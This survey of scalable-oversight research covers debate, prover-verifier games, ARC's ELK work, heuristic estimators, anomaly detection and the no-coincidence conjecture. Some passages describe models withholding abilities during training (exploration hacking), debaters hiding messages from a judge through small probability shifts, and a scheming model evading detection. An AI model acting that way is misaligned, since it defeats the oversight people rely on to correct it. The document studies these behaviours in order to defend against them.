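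Experiments give some reason to worry about human judges. In *Confirmation Bias*, presented in January 2026, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols had seemed to help people check AI answers. They found that the participants probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so the earlier successes are weak evidence about overseeing stronger systems.

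Irving cites automated safety research as a case where bias could matter, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents doing such research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if none of them is trying to deceive. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

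### Ten reports from one source

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 1% chance that a software library has a hidden flaw. Ten security blogs then report the flaw. Each blog had an 80% chance of reporting it if it were real and a 20% chance if it were not, so one report multiplies the odds by four. Ten independent reports multiply them by 4^10, or about a million. If the other nine blogs copied the first, the ten reports together multiply the odds by only four.

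| What the judge believes about the reports | Chance that the flaw is real |
|---|---|
| Certainly independent | 99.99% |
| 90% likely to be independent, 10% likely to be copies of one report | 8% |
| Certainly copies of one report | 4% |

The middle row shows that a 10% chance of copying is enough to remove nearly all of the support that the extra reports seemed to provide. Ten independent blogs would almost never all be wrong, so if the flaw is not real, copying is by far the most likely explanation for their agreement.

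Debate can miss this mistake even when every subclaim is true. Alice correctly says that each of the ten blogs reported the flaw, and she adds that a claim is true if most reports support it. Her argument is stable, and Bob will find no false subclaim. To catch the mistake, somebody has to reject her rule for combining the reports.

The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate calls its independence requirement *s-supportedness*. Every human judgement in the argument must have s other questions that bear on it, and the answer to each must agree with the correct judgement with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), even given the answers to the others. Here n is the length of the original question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that verifying this requires knowledge of how the evidence came about, which nobody can get by putting more questions to the judge.

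Evidence can also be plentiful but useless. Irving points out that a debater could rewrite a problem as a polynomial, whose values at many points would all count as evidence about the answer. The theorem excludes this trick by requiring Alice to know the answers to her subclaims, and she usually would not know the polynomial's values.

The UK AI Security Institute asks how to recognise independent evidence in fields such as engineering and mathematics, what kind of independence the proofs need, and for which topics it holds. It also asks if debate itself could determine whether pieces of evidence are independent. A debate about whether the blogs copied each other would need its own evidence, such as publication times, and that evidence might share a source too. Bowkis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

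### Honest answers that may be wrong

The theorems guarantee correct answers only when the AI system can support them with a stable argument. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a debate could output anything on other questions. For example, nobody can know whether a particular start-up will survive for five years, but a system may have a best guess, and a protocol that reliably drew it out would be useful. The institute hopes that honesty, in the sense of reporting this best guess, would require less stability and less computing power than correctness.

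Its candidate definition counts an AI system as honest if no small circuit can tell the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones more than about ε better than chance. The circuit can call on anything the system is able to work out. Suppose the system makes predictions about 1,000 start-ups and gets 300 wrong. If most of the wrong predictions are about companies that had already run out of money, and the system could have checked this, it could have known better. If no check of this kind separates the wrong predictions from the right ones, the system had no way to avoid its mistakes.

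The definition looks too strict. An honest forecaster will be right more often about a company with ten years of guaranteed income than about one founded last week. A circuit that separates easy cases from hard ones would therefore beat chance, so the forecaster would count as dishonest. Comparing only predictions made with the same stated confidence might fix this. The institute calls the definition an initial guess, and both of the 2026 papers on stable arguments prove correctness rather than honesty.

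### One prover instead of two

In a prover-verifier game, a verifier learns to solve tasks by interacting with a prover. The UK AI Security Institute asks which problems allow guarantees in this setting, and whether guarantees are impossible for any problems people care about.

*How to Avoid Debate* cites a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover proof system works for every computation that consults an oracle. If a computation's output depends on all of a million human judgements being right, the verifier has to check all of them. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

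In one of its protocols, the prover writes down every question and answer and sends a short cryptographic code that commits it to them. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result if those answers are right. The verifier picks 2/ε of the answers at random and checks them with a person. For ε = 1%, that is 200 checks, however long the computation is. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most about 13%, and repeating the check lowers that chance. The protocol needs no second AI system, so it doesn't have to assume that two systems are equally capable or that one is honest. It does assume that the prover cannot break the cryptography.

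Robustness is a demanding condition. *How to Avoid Debate* opens with the example of a long legal contract, which one bad clause is enough to ruin. It suggests adding redundancy by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but that would not help much with the contract. With 1,000 passages and five people judging each, three wrong answers out of 5,000 can still change the result. The verifier would need more than 3,000 checks, while asking one person about every passage would take only 1,000.

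The verifier also needs a description of the whole computation. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to handle tasks that people don't know how to do, which are the ones where oversight matters most.

### Withheld answers

In exploration hacking, a model withholds its best moves during training. To prevent this, the UK AI Security Institute suggests letting debaters propose improvements to answers that are correct but not the best available. A debater would then have a reason to reveal a better answer that its opponent withheld. This might fail if the two debaters are copies of one model, since both could withhold the same answer.

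UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks how debate changes when a system knows it is being trained. Economists usually treat people's goals as fixed, but training can alter an AI system's goals in response to what it does. A theorem showing that honesty earns the highest payoff gives little reason to expect honesty from a system that would give up some payoff to keep its goals.

Models can already withhold answers when researchers teach them to. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively. The models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still performing well on related tasks. Leading models without this fine-tuning sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training,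 and did so more often when they had picked up that information indirectly from their surroundings. The experiments did not involve debate, so they do not show whether an opponent would expose this behaviour.

### Free choices among good answers

A system could use its choice among acceptable answers to serve a hidden aim. No single choice need do much harm, but the effects could build up over time. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) proposes a zero-sum game in which, at equilibrium, the system gains nothing from these choices. As an alternative to restricting the choices, the UK AI Security Institute asks for a proof that a system is picking arbitrarily among equally good options. It also wants any restriction to work even if the system underperforms on purpose so that people restrict it too little.

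Debate has the same weakness. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with a correct answer and still use its arguments to pass on unrelated information. The paper studies the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability for each step. The judge rules against a disputed report only if it appears to be off by at least a set tolerance, so Alice can signal a hidden yes or no by shifting her reports slightly up or down. The tolerance is 1/600 when K, the limit on how much small errors can grow, is 1.

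The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift. If Alice halves the shift to be safer, she needs four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount, and a long debate may have that many. Holland and colleagues propose checking for discrepancies that persist over a window of several rounds. This leaves Alice less room for steady shifts but gives the judge more work. The check targets only this way of signalling and does not guarantee that a transcript carries no hidden information.

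## Formalising heuristic arguments

Researchers use debate to seek honest answers by having AI systems argue with each other. ARC has instead looked for honest answers inside a single model. It first asked how to make a model report what it internally represents, which led it to ask what would count as an explanation of a model's behaviour. It then began looking for a formal theory of heuristic arguments, which give reasoned but revisable estimates where nobody has a proof.

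### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose a company trains a model to predict what the cameras in a vault will show, and uses it to choose actions meant to keep a diamond safe. Some actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while the cameras show it still in place. The predicted video looks the same in both cases, but the model may represent the difference internally, because predicting the video requires modelling what happens in the vault. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train such a model to report this kind of internal information, a problem usually called ELK.

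The obvious method is to train a "reporter" that answers questions by reading the model's internal state, using cases where people know the answers. But this training would reward both a direct translator, which converts what the model represents into terms people understand, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ when tampering fools people, and training may produce the simulator if it is simpler.

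ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one person would propose a training strategy and another would describe a conceivable situation in which it produced the wrong reporter. In early 2022 ARC invited the public to take part, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 per proposal. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy could win without solving ELK, as long as defeating it required a counterexample ARC had not already published.

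ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, and *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 for eight of them. Overall, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

ARC's *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by strategy and gives counterexamples. One strategy rewards the reporter when another AI can use its answers for some other task. This is better than rewarding unpredictable answers, which a reporter can produce by answering at random. More than one strategy failed because training might find an obfuscated version of the bad reporter, which misbehaves if the prediction model does not work as expected. That version could still be simpler than direct translation. The contest produced many ideas but did not solve ELK.

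### From honest answers to explanations

ARC had told contestants that better data probably wouldn't be enough, and that training would have to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its answers. Its next idea was to use the model's weights to explain why the model usually predicts a picture of a diamond. If that explanation didn't cover a new prediction, someone might have tampered with the cameras.

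A proof would be one kind of explanation, but nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights will lead it to predict a stationary diamond. ARC wanted something weaker that still depended on how the model works. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps:

1. Formalise heuristic arguments, so that "explanation" has a definition.
2. Find explanations for a model's important behaviours.
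3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. It saw the second step as the main risk because it had no simple reason to think finding explanations was feasible.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) worked on the first step in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their main example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by 2.

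A random number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1 in 14 near a million. If we know nothing about how x being prime relates to x + 2 being prime, we can treat the two as independent and multiply, which gives a chance of about 1 in 190 that both are prime. Adding these chances for every x up to a million gives about 6,250 expected pairs. The total grows without limit as the range grows, so the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs.

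The presumption of independence is the rule of estimating E[XY] as E[X] × E[Y] until someone shows that X and Y are related. For example, suppose X is 1 if a random number x is prime and 0 otherwise, and Y is the same for x + 2. X and Y are related because if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number of similar size. Accounting for this doubles the estimate of E[XY].

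Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3. But if x is not a multiple of 3, then x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3. The estimate therefore falls to (1/2)/(2/3), or 3/4, of what it was. For 5 the factor is 15/16, and larger primes have smaller effects.

| Links taken into account | Twin prime pairs up to a million |
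|---|---|
| None | about 6,250 |
| Division by 2 | about 12,500 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | about 9,370 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | about 8,790 |
| Division by every prime | about 8,250 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

Together these arguments raise the first estimate by about 30%, but another argument could change it completely. For example, the same method gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, until we account for the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The only such pair is 2 and 3.

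Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to chance from the possibility of a missed link. The estimated probability includes only the first. An estimate that a model will fail once in a trillion requests would likewise not account for a missed link.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

A *heuristic estimator* would be an efficient algorithm for this kind of reasoning. Given a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments, it returns a best guess at X. Unlike a proof checker, which can't settle a claim without a valid proof, it always returns a number, even with no arguments. It takes a set of arguments because a later argument can undermine an earlier one.

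Christiano and colleagues asked for six properties:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates are linear, so given the same arguments, the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
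5. Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" precisely enough. In 2022, the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six.

Simple candidates fail quickly. For example, an estimator could return the midpoint of the best proven bounds. If A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them, this estimator returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

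Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. In the twin prime table, a correct observation about odd numbers moves the estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, which is further from the true count. This can happen by chance, but someone who picks valid arguments to mislead will usually succeed, which is a concern if the arguments describe a model that may be deceptive.

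ARC wanted an estimator to resist misleading arguments in cases where a large revision would be surprising, such as the number of twin primes. Once the estimator has the standard argument, further arguments should not change its estimate much. A designer could meet this requirement on any fixed list of examples by hard-coding the answers, so ARC planned to keep a large private set of test cases.

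### Properties that are hard to achieve together

Christiano and colleagues suggested a simpler problem, estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. The crudest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. For one small circuit in their paper, it gives 30/64 (about 47%) instead of the correct 25% because two gates share an input. They also designed an estimator that takes advice about which correlations to track, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

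Neyman studied linearity and respect for proofs (the second and third properties) for circuits in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). An appealing version of the third property would require that an estimator given one proof that f(x) is at least 0 for every x never return a negative estimate of f(x) for any particular x. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, Neyman also proved that no fast estimator can do this and meet ARC's other requirements unless P = PP.

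P is the class of yes-or-no questions that efficient algorithms can answer. PP includes questions such as whether more than half of a circuit's inputs make it output 1. PP contains all of NP, so P = PP would be even more surprising than an efficient algorithm for every question in NP. ARC settled for an estimator that can require a separate proof for each x.

### The matrix-completion prizes

ARC had a similar difficulty with variances. A symmetric matrix M is *positive semidefinite* (PSD) if vᵀMv is at least 0 for every vector v. Every covariance matrix is PSD, because vᵀMv is then the variance of a weighted sum of the variables, and a variance can't be negative.

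Suppose X, Y and Z each have a variance of 1. The covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z are both 0.9, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If an estimator sets it to 0, the variance of X − Y + Z would be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which is impossible. Any value from 0.62 to 1 would avoid such contradictions.

In May 2023, ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to each of two problems, stated in *Prizes for matrix completion problems*:

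1. If only m entries of an n × n matrix are known, among them the whole diagonal, is there an Õ(nm)-time algorithm that decides whether some way of filling the gaps makes the matrix real, symmetric and PSD?
2. Given an n × n matrix A and a set of m entries of AAᵀ, with m at least proportional to n, can we find in time Õ(nm) a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those entries?

Here Õ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. ARC would also pay for a proof that no algorithm is fast enough, and the proof could rely on any hardness assumption already in the literature.

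These problems stood in for estimating the variance of a neural network's output. If A contains the weights of one layer, and the inputs to that layer are independent with variance 1, then AAᵀ contains the covariances of the layer's outputs before any further processing. An argument about the network might consist of m of those covariances. Each takes about n multiplications to compute, so checking the argument takes about nm steps. ARC wanted an estimator that would not take much longer. With n = 1 million and m = 10 million, nm is 10^13, while computing all of AAᵀ by the schoolbook method would take about 10^18 steps.

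Nobody submitted a complete solution. ARC closed the contest in December 2023 and paid three partial prizes of $500. One went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, one to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the task to computing a particular matrix norm, and one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for their analysis.

Bagchi and Stavrianos had argued that the required precision was a likely obstacle. ARC wanted the running time to grow with the logarithm of the precision, so that each extra correct digit would add about the same amount of work. With the obvious methods, the running time grows polynomially with the precision, so six more digits could multiply the work by a million. ARC came to think only polynomial growth was possible. Algorithms with polynomial growth appeared in January 2024, based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over PSD matrices.

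By then ARC no longer required one completed matrix to give a non-negative variance for every weighted sum. The estimate for a particular sum only has to be non-negative once someone supplies a proof that the sum's variance cannot be negative. In the example above, an estimator could leave the covariance of X and Z at 0 until someone points out that the variance of X − Y + Z cannot be negative, and then revise it. This requirement is easier to meet, but it allows an estimator to return impossible values until someone supplies the relevant proof.

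*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations requires the current estimate to equal the expected value of later estimates. Suppose an estimator has received only the argument about odd numbers and returns 12,500 twin prime pairs. If it could also predict that later arguments would lower the estimate to 8,250, it should return 8,250 immediately. A single argument could still make an estimate worse, but not in a way the estimator could predict.

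### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC planned to use explanations for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for cases where a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a thief who swaps a diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off atoms that have not moved. Here it stays the same because the copy is perfect, so the usual explanation fails.

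The post also gives a more abstract version. A function f combines a model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Given training examples and a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f has the same causes as the variation in f across the training examples. Ordinary anomaly detection flags strange inputs, but here a strange input can be harmless if the model handles it in the usual way.

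ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that answers honestly in training to survive and later lies to help a rebellion. If the model lied through a different mechanism from the one behind its honest answers, a detector could flag the first lie, and people could shut the model down and retrain it. ARC acknowledged that this would not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people could not judge the flagged case. ARC suggested backdoors as a test, because the defender knows that two mechanisms exist and only has to recognise the trigger when it appears.

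Telling mechanisms apart may be hard even in simple mathematics. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test, a version of which showed above that 91 is not prime. A number n passes if dividing a^n by n leaves a remainder of a, for a random a below n. Nearly every number that passes is prime, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. A detector would have to distinguish the reason 561 passes from the reason primes pass. Other efficient tests can separate 561 from the primes, but there may be no efficient test that separates mechanisms inside a network.

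ARC once expected quick progress on this step. In a 2026 ARC post, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that he cannot begin to explain how it would work. It is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well on their training tasks. He does not speak for all of ARC and says many colleagues are still optimistic, but he lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. *MAD Agenda*, a personal web page from outside ARC, proposes some mathematical conjectures that would count as progress if settled.

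### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's answers

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he writes that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and that he gives them about 0%.

Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments informally, but Matolcsi doubts that anyone will find a formal language for all of them. ARC also relies on the idea that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation, which it later developed into its no-coincidence conjecture. The potential counterexample that most worries Matolcsi is the Hadamard conjecture, about matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could find no simple argument for it.

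He worries most about facts that a model simply picks up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation has to take some such facts as given. But if it also takes "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, it is useless for safety.

Researchers also need to decide how much to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that generates plans to deceive people.

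Anomaly detection has a similar problem with how broadly to define "the usual reason". If the definition is too narrow, a burglar with a new type of drill could set off a false alarm even though the diamond is safe. If it is too broad, Matolcsi argues, it may also cover betrayal, since a scheming model behaves well in training and later betrays people for the same reason, to gain power.

One ARC researcher replied that the best argument for the work did not depend on the specific plan Matolcsi had criticised. The researcher said that a formal framework that could be convincingly applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete account of how a network works would be. Matolcsi answered that reaching this goal would still require a way to handle facts learned from data. After more thought, the researcher agreed that no realistic safety application could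 avoid the issue.

In 2026 another ARC researcher replied that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. For example, it would no longer treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. An explanation should predict how much losing the queen lowers a model's chance of winning more accurately than playing out a set of games would.

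Each estimator now also comes in versions with different computing budgets. A random network should need no explanation, and a trained network with a trillion parameters should need one with roughly as many, which researchers would build up during training. That one explanation should help answer typical questions about the network. Questions about unimportant details would take more computing time rather than a longer explanation, so ARC would not have to choose what to explain.

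The same researcher argues that "the model behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, while "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to represent. A method that favours simple facts about the data would therefore accept only the second. ARC had not yet tested this, and the researcher expects to do so only after ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

This does more to clarify what to explain than to show that anyone can explain it. The researcher acknowledges that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps, but expects them to make success or failure clear sooner. ARC has made more progress with random networks, where it has estimators that can beat sampling. For networks with learned structure, ARC admits in its 2026 post that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and describes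 continued failure to find one as "a huge red flag".

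## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In its plan to explain neural networks, ARC assumes that explanations exist. In 2023 it turned this assumption into a conjecture about circuits, which it published in February 2025. ARC said at the time of publication that its wider agenda partly depended on the conjecture, but that it had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while.

### Gowers's principle

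The idea comes from the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are often confident about statements nobody has proved. For example, most of them believe that every digit appears equally often in π. If 11% of the digits were 3s, there would be about 110,000 of them in the first million digits, compared with the 100,000, give or take a few hundred, expected by chance. Gowers's answer is that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason, and nobody can see a reason for 3s to be more common than other digits in π.

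A reason does not have to be a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, in which primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand why this should happen, but the only proof at the time assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

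ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. It replaced mathematics in general with circuits, the coincidence with a property that a circuit is very unlikely to have, and the reason with a short string that helps an algorithm recognise the circuit as special.

### The statement

In a *reversible* circuit, each gate's outputs determine its inputs. For example, the Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. A reversible circuit on 3n bits permutes the 2^(3n) possible strings, so no two inputs produce the same output.

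Such a circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which takes C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

1. For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

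ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each layer passes every bit through one gate, and each gate is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. ARC doubts that the exact recipe matters much, but some recipes would make the conjecture trivially true. For example, a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zeros string to itself, so it can never have property P, and a verifier that rejected every circuit would succeed.

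To see how unlikely P is, take n = 3. There are 512 inputs of nine bits, and 64 of them end in three zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of the 64 has about a 1 in 8 chance of producing an output that ends in three zeros, so we would expect eight such cases. The chance of none is about (7/8)^64, or 1 in 5,000. In general, 2^(2n) inputs each have a chance of 2^(−n), so the chance of none is

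(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, this is about 1 in 10^445.

Even that is not outrageous enough, because there are so many circuits. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explains that P is meant to be so unlikely that no circuit would have it by chance. With n = 10, ARC's recipe allows around 10^7,800 circuits, so many of them could have the property by luck. With n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, and each has about a 1 in 10^455,000 chance of having the property, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Small values of n don't undermine the conjecture, because V can try every input.

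Some circuits have property P for an obvious structural reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structural reason for it, and that a single formal language can express all of these reasons.

### Why the verifier must make mistakes

V cannot simply accept the circuits with property P and reject the rest. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no visible pattern. The first n bits don't affect whether P holds, so only 2^n cases matter instead of 2^(2n). Each breaks P with probability 2^(−n), so the circuit satisfies P by chance with probability (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^n), or about 1/e.

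About 37% of these circuits therefore have property P, and there may be no reason why a particular one does beyond its unused bits. The first condition still requires V to accept every circuit that has P. The advice can only show that the first n bits are unused, which is equally true of the other 63%, so V will accept those too. This does not violate the second condition, because very few random circuits leave n bits unused.

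An accepted π is therefore weaker than a proof. It shows that the circuit has some structure that could plausibly give it property P.

### Two versions that failed

ARC first considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, where the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier needs no advice in this case, because it can run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output is 1. A circuit that behaved like a random function would pass 20 of these tests only about once in a million times.

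Random circuits of this kind also do not behave like random functions, because ordinary gates lose information. An AND gate that outputs 0, for instance, could have received any of three input pairs. After enough layers, most circuits drawn from some natural distributions give the same output for every input, so it is no coincidence when one of them always outputs 1.

ARC next tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. The sampling trick fails here because, with n = 50, a tester would typically need about 10^15 random inputs to find one that gives all zeros. But the gates still lose information, so the second problem remained. Reversible gates solve it because they cannot map two inputs to the same output. ARC has said it would revise the conjecture again if somebody found a sampling method that made the reversible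 version trivial too.

### Why 99% and not 100%

If V never accepted a circuit that lacked property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. To show this, ARC starts with any ordinary circuit C that has n input bits and one output bit. It builds a reversible circuit C′ on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

- If C(x) = 1, C′ leaves all three blocks unchanged.
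- If C(x) = 0, C′ flips every bit of z and leaves x and y unchanged.

Property P concerns the inputs where z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1 for some x, then z stays all zeros for that x, and C′ lacks property P. If C(x) = 0 for every x, then C is called *unsatisfiable*, z always becomes all ones, and C′ has property P. So C′ has the property exactly when C is unsatisfiable. For example, "x₁ AND x₂" outputs 1 on the input 11, so its C′ lacks the property, whereas "x₁ AND NOT x₁" never outputs 1, so its C′ has it.

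ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable". The difference matters because the question of whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input is as hard as any in coNP. If a verifier made no mistakes, "yes" answers to this question would have short certificates, and so would "yes" answers to every question in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such certificates also exist for property P.

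An obvious objection is that theorists who reject NP = coNP should also doubt a weaker version of it. ARC acknowledges that many do, and ARC itself thinks that NP and coNP differ. Hilton replies that 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. For example, the share of zeros in a long random string of bits will almost certainly be between 49.9% and 50.1%, but the string could be all zeros. V has to determine whether each circuit has property P to get every circuit right, but to get 99% right it only has to detect anything non-random that could give a circuit the property. It might begin by counting the gates of each type and flagging any circuit with unusual proportions.

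This reply explains how the weaker statement could be true even if the stronger one is false. It gives less reason to believe the weaker one, because V must still accept every circuit with property P, including any designed to look random. ARC has sampled small reversible circuits with property P, and the reason they had it was always obvious. But sampling finds typical circuits, and a counterexample could be very unusual.

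### From circuits to trained networks

ARC cares about the conjecture because it wants to explain why a trained network performs well. Its reasoning needs five premises:

1. A trained network does something a random network would almost never do, which is to predict its training data well.
2. When a computation does something that unlikely, its structure contains a reason.
3. The reason fits into a string of manageable length that an efficient algorithm can use.
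4. Somebody can find this string, perhaps by building it up during training.
5. The string is useful for safety, for example for estimating how often the network will fail.

The conjecture covers the second and third premises, but only for one property of one kind of circuit. ARC says it might stop believing that networks can be explained in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false.

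The link to the first premise is only an analogy. Good performance on training data is an average, so an algorithm can check it by running the network on a sample, without a verifier. A conjecture stated directly about trained networks would therefore have the same flaw as ARC's first attempt. Sampling doesn't explain why the performance is good, which is what ARC wants to know.

Critics of the second premise argue that many facts about computations have no short reason. If a simple program halts after exactly 100 steps, the only explanation may be that somebody ran it and it stopped then. Hilton agrees, but says such facts are not surprising. There are 1,024 statements that take ten bits to write down, and if each had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true by luck. The principle applies only when there are more coincidences than this kind of counting would predict.

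*refuting NCP*, a set of rough personal notes, records several failed attempts to find a counterexample. One attempt considered logical statements that are almost certainly true of random objects but usually need exponentially long proofs in the standard systems. According to the notes, Hilton objected that a counterexample has to be very unlikely according to a heuristic argument, so a statement that everyone expected to be true doesn't qualify, even if its proof is long.

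The third premise could hold for an uninteresting reason. The conjecture doesn't require π to describe the circuit's structure, so a verifier might use advice that explains nothing. ARC thinks that if the question is settled by some unsatisfying technicality, the conjecture will probably turn out to be true. Similarly, according to the notes, the general principle probably holds for "dumb reasons" in many systems that can be compressed, but not everywhere.

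ARC had already seen this happen in a simpler setting, a random graph with three groups of n points. Each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. With 10,000 points in each group and a probability of 1/100, we expect about a million triangles. ARC treated a graph with somewhat more than n^1.75 triangles, or 10 million in this case, as an outrageous coincidence. It allowed V only enough time to read the list of connections, since with polynomial time V could count the triangles itself. A suitable verifier exists, and other researchers extended the result to polygons with more sides. Hilton says ARC found the reason it exists relatively uninteresting, because the setting was not rich enough, and moved on to circuits.

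The conjecture does not include the fourth premise, because it requires only that π exists. If somebody obfuscated a circuit that has property P for an obvious reason, π could consist of the original circuit, an explanation of why it has P, and the random choices made in rewriting it. V could then repeat the rewriting and check the result, so the obfuscated circuit would not refute the conjecture. But someone who had only the rewritten circuit might have no feasible way to find π. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues study how to build such obfuscation from small random changes to reversible circuits, the kind that ARC uses.

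Even a proof of the conjecture would therefore leave most of the work on trained networks undone. It would mainly remove one reason to think that work is impossible.

### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson tried to bring the conjecture closer to real neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). They needed random networks that behave like random functions, but many do not, for much the same reason as ordinary circuits.

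The problem is easiest to see with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When a wide random network receives two unrelated inputs, the correlation between the signals they produce is about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.60 after three. With enough layers it approaches 1, so the network responds to almost every input in the same way. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that these correlations shrink toward zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard normal inputs. The tanh function meets both conditions, but ReLU does so only if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output.

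In their conjecture, the unlikely property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. Such an output represents a catastrophe. The verifier has to satisfy the same two conditions as before, with random tanh networks in place of random circuits.

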